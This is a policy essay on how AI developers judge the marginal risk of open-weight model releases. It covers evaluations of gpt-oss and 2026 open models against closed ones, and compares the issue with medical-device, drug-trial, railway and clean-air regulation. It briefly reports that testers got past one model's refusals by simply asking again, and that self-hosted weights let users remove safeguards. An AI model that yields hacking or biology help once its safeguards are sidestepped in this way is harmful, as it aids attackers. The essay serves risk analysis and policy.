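SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues found their modified model one point ahead of o3 in practical knowledge and behind it on their other biology tests. In the model card, which covers the version OpenAI released, o3 leads in practical knowledge too.

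In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. Extra training in hacking helped little, because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

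Wallace and colleagues, whose comparison supported the release of gpt-oss, concluded that it might add a small amount of new biological capability but posed little marginal risk. They called the results noisy and warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large step.

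### A baseline that moved during the test

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. It says that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment and that it added them to the comparison. SecureBio had found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528, but OpenAI's later tests found that the two new models were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The case that gpt-oss added little therefore became stronger during the assessment, partly because other companies had released their models first. SecureBio had finished its analysis before the new models came out, so this part of the case relies on OpenAI's internal tests.

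*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises this approach. They write that OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models was "based on a moving target", tied to the company's internal framework and made without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

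The criticism is right about the comparison with other open models, but it does not apply to the High threshold in biology, which has a fixed baseline of 2021. The complaint about oversight is partly right. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the model-testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. But they were advising on how to test the model, and OpenAI still decided whether to release it.

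The comparison also had some technical weaknesses. OpenAI modified its own model but not the others, because it lacked the capacity to retrain them all. This probably erred on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was. For a closer match, the researchers compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other models as published. On most tests, some other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But OpenAI did not measure which model is best after modification, which an attacker would want to know.

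The phrase "some other open model" also matters, because it need not be the same model on each test. OpenAI found that no single open model consistently beat the others in biology. An example with invented scores shows why this could hide an increase:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 46.7 |
| Existing model B | 40 | 60 | 40 | 46.7 |
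| Existing model C | 40 | 40 | 60 | 46.7 |
| New model | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

On every test, at least one existing model scores slightly higher than the new one, so an evaluator who compares them test by test would find no advance. That conclusion holds for an attacker who runs all three existing models and knows which to use for each task. An attacker who runs only one model would raise their average score from about 47 to 58 by switching to the new model. The published results don't show how closely gpt-oss resembled the new model in this example.

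Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had judged marginal risk only by test scores, although a model might also add risk by being easier to run or retrain. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b to run on machines with as little as 16. This helps small businesses and researchers, but it also makes switching easier for anyone who could not run a larger model, an effect that a comparison of test scores does not measure.

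One of the reviewers' recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt was to calculate how well closed and open models could perform together, with the open model filling in where the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all its test questions, because most were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This was a fair point about those tests, but OpenAI still had no measure of what gpt-oss would add for someone who also had access to a closed model.

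### The leading open models of 2026

Since gpt-oss, government institutes have published much of the evidence about leading open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two such models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with closed models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

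AISI then had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

From these results, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one comes from only two models, so it is not certain that the lag has shrunk. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have overestimated the lag. It also cautions that the estimate applies only to hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier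 estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI capabilities in general.

Even if the lag between open and closed models stays constant, the baseline rises because closed models keep improving. If the lag shrinks, open models are progressing through the same levels of capability faster than closed models did.

The lag also does not account for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. An open model that adds no new capability can still add risk if it makes an existing capability much cheaper.

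These models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. It appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

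According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models in capability, but it could be more useful than Claude to someone whose requests Claude refuses. The capability lag therefore understates how much risk an open release can add.

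Estimates of GLM-5.2's ability vary with the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai, which did not respond to Axios' request for comment, might have illegally trained the model on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, even closed models would be helping to raise the open baseline.

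Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2, and said it would publish the weights at the end of the month. Within a day, according to The Wire China, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for one kind of programming. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability and found it far behind that of the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2's. K3's safeguards did not block offensive work. A developer that used the programming leaderboard to judge which capabilities K3 had already made public would have badly overestimated its hacking ability.

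The strongest hacking ability available in an open-weight model thus rose at least twice that summer, first with GLM-5.2 and then with K3. Each model surpassed earlier open models rather than duplicating what was already public, and releases of this kind add to total risk.

### Did the comparison change?

The table sets out what each model's assessors compared it with.

| Model | Who assessed it | Compared with | Finding |
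|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta | Internet search | No significant uplift in planning an attack |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek, in a later version of its paper | Other leading models' safeguards | Moderate safety, about equal to GPT-4o |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI, with tests by SecureBio | Three open models, o3 and human experts | Below the High threshold, with little advance over other open models |
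| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | AISI | Closed models | Five months behind on short hacking tasks, and further behind on a long one |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, CAISI and SaferAI | Mainly closed models | Four to seven months behind in hacking, with weak safeguards |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Closed models and GLM-5.2 | Ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models in hacking |

Meta's 2024 study compared its model with search engines, while OpenAI's 2025 study compared its model with other open models. This difference between two companies doesn't mean that either changed its mind. OpenAI said it gave more weight than in its earlier releases to how far the model went beyond existing technology, because it could do little about an open model after release.

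The trend doesn't continue neatly into 2026. AISI and CAISI mostly compared open models with closed ones to learn how much time defenders have to prepare, not to decide whether to release a model. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results from hacking tests for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't tell which baseline, if any, Z.ai used.

The choice of baseline became more important as models improved. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

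That study included o3, and SecureBio's tests had put the modified gpt-oss at about o3's level. OpenAI might therefore have found substantial uplift on similar tasks if it had compared gpt-oss with internet search. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss appeared to add very little. Both results could be accurate, and a developer that reported only one would give a misleading picture.

Not all recent evidence points to large uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a trial with 527 teams covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Overall uplift stayed below the researchers' threshold, though it was slightly above the threshold for radiological weapons. Biological weapons caused the least concern. A laboratory study by Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but with only eight participants it could have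 detected only a very large effect. Success on a computer may not carry over to a laboratory, so Zhang and colleagues' figure does not mean that novices are four times as likely to make a weapon.

### Did standards fall because of the argument?

To show that marginal-risk reasoning lowered a release standard, one would need a case where a model failed a developer's fixed test and the developer released it anyway because similar models were public. gpt-oss is not such a case. By OpenAI's assessment, it passed both the fixed test and the comparison with other open models, so the comparison was an additional requirement.

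OpenAI's competitor clause did not apply to gpt-oss, because the clause covers safeguards on models that have reached High or Critical capability, and gpt-oss had reached neither level. No developer publicly invoked such a clause for any of the releases described here.

Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer could then face a harder case, in which its model exceeds its fixed threshold but adds little to what people can already download. Its decision on whether to release the model would show whether it relies on the threshold or on marginal risk.

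The average standard can also fall because less careful developers enter the field, even if nobody changes their own rules. Suppose a careful company makes one of the two open releases in one year and one of ten the next. If only that company tests thoroughly for misuse, the share of well-tested releases falls from a half to a tenth. Özcan and colleagues observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models without evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. This fits the pattern, but it doesn't mean that either company ever had a higher standard or that gpt-oss lowered it.

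Commercial and political pressure could also explain the releases. Meta had reasons to publish Llama 2 that did not involve marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues note that governments in Europe, China and the United States want more open AI. The day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. A company with such incentives might release a model anyway and cite other open models as a convenient justification.

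Developers may also have become less cautious because the evidence was reassuring. When Meta released Llama 3.1, studies that used internet search as a baseline were finding no significant uplift, and it would have been reasonable to relax a standard that assumed significant uplift. This explains the releases of 2024 better than those of 2026, because by 2026 researchers had found large improvements on some tasks, and one trial had reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

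Some early thresholds may have been too low. gpt-oss did better than most experts in practical biological knowledge but worse than most at correcting laboratory procedures. It would have counted as dangerous under a threshold based only on practical knowledge, but not under one that required skill with procedures. OpenAI's reviewers suggested dropping one of the procedure tests from its thresholds because the test represented real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it knew of no good replacement. When a developer changes such a test, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or lowering the standard so it can release its next model.

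As models improve, an unchanged standard can also become harder to apply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 although it could not confidently rule out that the model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold. If a developer used to require clear evidence that a model was below a threshold and now accepts uncertainty, its standard has fallen in practice. The limits of testing may explain this better than a competitor's release does.

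The published record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it contains the reasons companies chose to give and mostly covers models that were released. If a developer quietly abandoned an open model because it failed a safety test, outsiders might never count that as evidence of a high standard. Internal records of rejected models and discarded baselines would be much more informative.

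### Models that developers held back

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. On 14 August 2026, it said it would wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave selected partners early access and planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. An observer they quote believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

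Z.ai demanded more of GLM-5.3 than it apparently had of GLM-5.2, which is evidence against a steady fall in standards. But the two-week delay is short, and the weights still can't be recalled once published. It is also unclear how Z.ai could restrict a function to verified users once anyone can download and retrain the model.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so other groups with enough data, skill and computing power could try to make similar improvements. An assessment of GLM-5.2 in June could not have covered every model that people might later make from it.

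Closed developers imposed longer-lasting limits. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI limited access to the hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had classified as Critical in cybersecurity, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards. These decisions cost the companies potential sales and show that they were still willing to withhold a model despite competition.

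These decisions are weaker evidence that the companies reject marginal-risk reasoning. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. A model well ahead of anything the public can use has a high marginal risk by almost any baseline, so the moving baseline and a fixed one both favour restricting it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI said it was applying its own standards and did not justify the delay by comparing the model with a competitor's.

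Restrictions on a closed model also become less effective as open models improve. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump. Until then, defenders with access to Mythos can look for flaws in their systems and repair them. Once an equivalent is public, Anthropic would have a marginal-risk argument for opening Mythos to everyone. Keeping the restrictions at that point would be much stronger evidence of a fixed standard than the original decision to impose them.

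## What happens in other fields when each case is judged against the last?

AI companies have compared their models with competitors' for only a few years, and outsiders see little of how they decide. Regulators in other fields have judged products by comparison for decades and have left better records. Their rules differ in how much worse a new product may be than the last, and in whether anyone tracks the total decline over successive products.

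### Medical devices

Before 1976, American companies could generally sell a medical device without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a high-risk device would have to show that it was safe and effective, a process called premarket approval. For most other devices, the maker only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in 1976. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after the section of the law that describes it.

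A new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate, if the two have the same intended use and technological characteristics. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions about safety.

The baseline was originally fixed at 1976. In 1990, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), Congress also allowed comparisons with devices that had reached the market since then. A company could now show that its device was equivalent to a second device, whose maker had shown it was equivalent to a third, and so on back to a product that nobody had tested for safety.

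In principle, this rule allows no decline in safety, because each device must be as safe as its predicate. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, shows how the rule could fail anyway. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the implant's predecessors, which include 95 devices going back more than five decades, 52 of them versions of the cup.

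The chain ended in three metal hips from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that these had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other artificial hips. Under the rules at the time, a company could cite a discontinued device, or even one its maker had recalled, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

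The ASR XL also relied on several predicates at once. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The researchers called this a "split predicate". OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had a similar weakness, since a different model could match gpt-oss on each test.

In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery at a high rate. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales had put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem earlier, because the Australian figures showed it after nine months.

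The hips at the start of the ASR XL's chain were already poor, and no later step required anyone to ask whether they had been good enough, so the ASR XL is not a clear case of small declines adding up. Other artificial hips provided a much better standard, but DePuy did not have to meet it.

Vaginal mesh, which surgeons used to support organs that had slipped out of place, has a similar history. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 devices to two products, one of them a mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. They found no clinical trial evidence in any of the 61 applications for clearance. For the products later tested in randomised trials, the first results appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

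*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) covers all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, and the predicates were on average only about four and a half years older. But the predicates had predicates of their own, so the typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. Of the 400 earlier devices in the network, 97% descended from just six meshes sold before 1976.

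Manufacturers had recalled three of the 400 devices because of flaws in design or materials, but only after three to five years on the market, which was long enough for other companies to cite them. As a result, 12 of the 74 recent meshes with a known ancestry descended from at least one recalled device.

These chains do not prove that devices became less safe. Each mesh could have been better than the one before, and Zargar and Carr acknowledged that it is hard to say how far a flaw passes from a predicate to later devices in the chain. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites more direct evidence. Researchers found that devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicate had a history of recalls. Inherited flaws could explain this, but so could the higher failure rates of some types of device.

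The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the whole system. In its 2011 report, the institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance, with some exceptions, is not designed to evaluate whether devices are safe and effective, and could not be made to do so while the standard remained equivalence to any previously cleared device. The committee thought improving the process would waste the FDA's limited resources and recommended that Congress eventually replace it.

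The same committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis. It had some confidence in many of the old devices because doctors had used them for decades. But it also found that the available information about devices already on sale was too poor to show how safe they were, so the reassurance is limited. It also could not determine whether the system had helped or hindered innovation, the main benefit a quicker route to market is supposed to bring.

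The FDA ended the chain for both products when it stopped accepting comparison with earlier devices as sufficient. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011 to study how patients were doing. In 2016, the agency began to require premarket approval for these implants. It also ordered safety studies of vaginal mesh in 2012. Heneghan and colleagues found that manufacturers responded to 79 of the 119 orders by taking the device off the market, and to another 26 by stopping sales for the use in question. Five years later, only seven studies were under way and none had reported results. The FDA moved mesh for prolapse into the high-risk class in 2016 and stopped the remaining sales in 2019 because the makers had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

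Even premarket approval is only a partial remedy. Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip implant, told UCSF (2013) that approval does not always involve randomised trials, which she wanted for high-risk devices.

The FDA was better placed to notice a problem than anyone who oversees AI releases. It received an application for every device that needed clearance, so researchers could reconstruct the chains years later. No public body holds comparable records on each AI model and the models its developer compared it with. National registries recorded thousands of similar hip operations, but nobody can wait for a large sample of AI-assisted catastrophes. DePuy could also protect future patients by no longer selling its implant, although this did not help patients who already had one. People can go on copying an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it.

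The comparison with hip implants makes AI look worse than it is in one respect. A copy of a faulty hip design does as much damage as the original, because each implant harms another patient, but an exact duplicate of a public AI model may give a determined attacker nothing new.

### Drug trials

When doctors already have a drug that saves lives, it is usually unethical to give some patients in a trial a placebo instead. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they only have to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. Patients may reasonably accept a slightly less effective drug if it is easier to take or has fewer side effects.

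The new drug can then become the comparator in the next trial. Statisticians use the term "biocreep" for the danger that a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, will end in one that does not work.

Suppose the original drug prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. The table shows how many deaths each successor prevents if it is as weak as the rule allows. Under the first rule, a new drug may prevent up to five fewer deaths than the latest one. Under the second, it must keep at least half of the latest drug's benefit, and under the third, at least half of the original drug's benefit.

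| Drug | Up to 5 fewer than the latest drug | Half of the latest drug's benefit | Half of the original drug's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1st successor | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd successor | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3rd successor | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4th successor | 0 | 1.25 | 10 |

The fixed margin of five deaths leads to a useless drug in four steps. If each new drug must keep half of the latest drug's benefit, the benefit never reaches zero, but the fourth successor prevents barely one death per 100 patients. Of these rules, only the third stops the decline, because its comparator is fixed. Researchers could also stop it by always comparing new drugs with the best approved drug. With a margin of five, every successor would then have to prevent at least 15 deaths.

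In practice, such a series is much less likely than the table suggests, because the maker of each new drug has to show that it falls within the margin. By the usual statistical standard, a drug whose true effect lies exactly at the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing the trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that four such drugs pass in a row is about one in 2.6 million. A drug normally has to be clearly better than the minimum to have a good chance of approval.

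Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, tested the danger with computer simulations. Each run consisted of a trial of an effective drug against a placebo, then ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's benefit. They varied how effective the new drugs were on average, how investigators chose the comparator and how investigators allowed for statistical uncertainty, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

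In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. Researchers running non-inferiority trials usually assume that the comparator works as well as it did in earlier trials. In one set of simulations, Everson-Stewart and Emerson dropped this assumption by reducing the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. This might happen in real trials if patients who respond well to an approved drug no longer volunteer.

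Such a change can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose the comparator prevented 20 deaths per 100 patients in its original trial but prevents only five per 100 in the new one. A group given a drug that does nothing will then have five more deaths per 100 patients than the group given the comparator. If the researchers still believe that the comparator prevents 20, they will conclude that the useless drug prevents 15, which is more than half of 20.

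The simulations give only limited reassurance because Everson-Stewart and Emerson defined biocreep as a series that ends with the approval of an ineffective or harmful drug. A decline from 20 prevented deaths to five would therefore not count, though most patients would consider it serious.

Real trials also have faults that make creep more likely. Patients may stop taking their assigned treatment or switch to the other one, which makes the two groups look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch, the chance that an unacceptably weak drug passes can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. At 10%, four such drugs would pass in a row about once in 10,000 series, which is still rare but 256 times as likely as at 2.5%.

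The size of the margin can depend on how researchers handle uncertainty in earlier results. Everson-Stewart and Emerson give the example of a lung cancer drug, pemetrexed, that was compared with an older one, docetaxel. In an earlier trial, patients without docetaxel had died at 1.78 times the rate of those who received it, with an uncertainty range of 1.14 to 2.86. If pemetrexed must keep half of docetaxel's benefit, one common method would allow a death rate up to about 20% higher than with docetaxel, while another would allow only about 6%.

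*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins in 174 real trials. It estimated the probability that a treatment that passed was worse than its comparator, and the median was 56%. This estimate assumes that 69% of the new treatments were worse before testing. Among those that passed, the share averaged 52% across the trials, so the margins screened out some of the worse treatments but not enough to prevent an overall decline. With a more optimistic starting assumption of 50%, the share fell to 36%. Many of the worse treatments might be only slightly worse, and the study did not follow any series of drugs over time.

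The danger seems greatest when each generation of products is tested only against the previous one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about coronary stents and artificial heart valves. Some trials of these devices set very wide margins for how much worse the new product could be, although it offered no clear advantage in other respects. For migraine prevention trials, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials in which the original comparator beat a placebo. According to *Through the looking glass*, the European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo group wherever possible, but this is often unethical when an existing treatment saves lives.

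A drug company has to show that its product is not worse than the comparator by more than a set margin, so a small trial with uncertain results will probably fail. AI developers do not usually face this burden of proof. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous uplift have usually looked for a statistically significant increase, and a small study is less likely to find one, which favours the developer. Under the drug rule, the developer would have to rule out any increase larger than the margin.

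Drug trials also measure outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks directly, while tests of AI models mostly measure proxies for harm. A patient who switches to a weaker drug stops taking the stronger one, but a new AI model is used alongside existing ones, so its risk can add to theirs.

One problem that does carry over from drugs is that a developer relying on an old test of a competitor's model assumes the model's effect has stayed the same. Since the test, people may have learned to get more out of the model, or defenders may have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

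### Railways

European engineers have a stricter rule for new transport systems, called GAMAB after the French "globalement au moins aussi bon" ("globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues quote a definition by which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". European railway standards include GAMAB among the principles engineers can use to decide how much risk is acceptable.

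"Globally" here means overall. A new driverless metro line can have a slightly higher risk of one type of accident than an older line, as long as a lower risk of other types makes up for it. The engineers therefore have to estimate the total risk of each system and compare the two.

GAMAB differs from a non-inferiority margin because it allows no worsening. If *R*₀ is the risk of the original system and each replacement must be no riskier than the one before, then

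*R*ₙ ≤ *R*ₙ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ *R*₁ ≤ *R*₀

However many replacements follow, none can be riskier than the original, whereas small permitted increases would add up.

The rule can also raise safety standards. Suppose an existing line causes two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and a new line causes one. If engineers must match the state of the art, the next line may cause no more than one. A moving baseline is harmless here because it can only move towards greater safety.

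This depends on which system the engineers choose for comparison. If they could pick any line still in operation, they could keep the old one, with two deaths, as their standard. Risk would not rise above that level, but new systems would not have to match the improvement. The 510(k) rule also required new devices to be as safe as old ones, but it let companies choose the older devices used for comparison, called predicates, including products that doctors had stopped using.

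The guarantee also depends on engineers being able to detect small differences in risk, since increases they miss can still accumulate. Railways have an advantage here because operators record accidents and near misses, and engineers can calculate how often components such as brakes and signals will fail. Even so, fatal accidents on a good railway are rare, so comparing two safe systems relies heavily on calculation.

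The comparison with AI is weaker than it first appears. GAMAB limits the risk of each system, not their combined risk. If a city replaces an old metro line with an equally safe one that carries the same number of passengers, the expected number of deaths stays the same. If it keeps the old line and the new one carries an equal number of additional passengers, the expected number of deaths doubles. The city may consider this worthwhile because it also gets twice as much transport.

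AI releases usually resemble the second case. A model exactly as dangerous as a competitor's would satisfy GAMAB, but releasing it could still nearly double the chance of losing control of an AI system. A rule against increasing risk would prevent risk from accumulating only if it applied to total risk, including the new model's, rather than to a comparison of the two models.

A new railway is also judged against a system that the authorities have already accepted as safe enough, whereas the most dangerous AI model on the market may never have received such approval. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Under GAMAB, that airline would have to match the state of the art rather than its worst competitor.

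### Clean air

The US Clean Air Act contains a rule that limits the total increase in pollution. National standards cap the concentration of several pollutants, but in the 1970s many places had air much cleaner than the standards required. If new factories had only needed to keep the air within those standards, industry could have polluted the cleanest places up to the limit. Congress adopted the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme in 1977 to stop this.

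The programme works roughly as follows:

1. The first large project in an area to apply for a permit fixes the baseline, which is the concentration of the pollutant at about that time.
2. Federal rules set an increment, the largest total increase over the baseline that the area may ever have.
3. Each later applicant adds its own expected pollution to the increases since the baseline date, including those from smaller sources that need no such permit.
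4. The authorities may not approve a project that would take the total above the increment.

The baseline stays the same after each approval. For fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) currently sets the annual increment at 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and 1 microgram per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas.

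Suppose an ordinary area has a baseline of 5 micrograms, and three identical factories apply one after another. Each would add 1.5. The first two bring the increase to 3 and receive permits. The third would bring it to 4.5, above the limit of 4, so it must cut its pollution by a third or persuade an existing factory to cut back. It would have passed as easily as the first two under a rule that compared each project with current conditions, because it adds no more than they did.

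The concentration must also stay below the national standard, even if part of the increment remains. Each large project must install the best available pollution controls, however much of the increment is left, so the first applicant cannot use it up just to avoid paying for filters.

American air has become much cleaner since 1977, but many other laws contributed, so this trend is poor evidence that the increments work. The design clearly prevents the drift that a moving baseline allows, but it has gaps. The baseline includes pollution that was already there, so an area that fixed its baseline late may have lost some of its clean air by then.

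A limit on total pollution still depends on someone adding up the contributions that seem too small to matter. The EPA has long allowed permit authorities to treat a project's effect as insignificant if it falls below a certain level. In 2013, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's rule for fine particles, after the EPA conceded that authorities needed the freedom to look more closely when an area was already near its limit, since even a tiny addition could push it over. In 2018, the agency issued new levels as non-binding guidance.

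A similar limit would be much harder to apply to AI. Officials can measure the concentration of particles in the air and express every factory's contribution in the same unit. They usually use computer models of how pollution spreads to estimate how much of the increment is left, but they can check those models against readings from air monitors. Nobody can directly measure the yearly probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, and experts' estimates of it may differ by more than any plausible increment.

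Unlike factories' contributions, which add up at least approximately, the risks from AI models also can't be summed, because models can complement or duplicate one another. A regulator would have to reassess the whole set of available models after each release instead of adding one number to a running total.

If an area exceeds its increment, the state has to correct the problem, for example by requiring existing factories to pollute less. The air then recovers, because most particles settle or wash out within days or weeks. But only better defences can reduce the risk that an open-weight model has added.

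The increment also goes mostly to whoever applies first. A factory owner who arrives late can build in another county, and few companies would rush to build a factory just to claim the rest of the increment. AI developers already compete to release their models first, so a shared limit that rewarded early applicants could make them hurry even more. The limit would also need a regulator with authority over every developer, because otherwise a developer in a country that had not joined could use up everyone's increment with one release.

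## What could a release be compared with so that total risk stays visible?

Total risk can drift upwards when developers compare each release with a baseline that earlier releases have raised. Developers and regulators could keep the baseline fixed, limit total risk instead of the risk each release adds, or keep the moving baseline and add other rules. AI companies already use some of these options, but others exist only as proposals or in other industries.

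### A dated baseline

The simplest remedy is to compare every new model with the tools people had on one fixed date. Evaluators list those tools and measure how much harm someone could do with them. If the date is in 2023, evaluators assessing a model released in 2027 must count all the help it gives beyond the 2023 tools, even if other models already give the same help.

Some companies already use a fixed past baseline for particular thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for models that could replace the few hundred leading specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example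 of what "otherwise" means. Without a date, every model after the first that could replace the specialists could escape the threshold, because a team could use the earlier model and would no longer need to recruit them.

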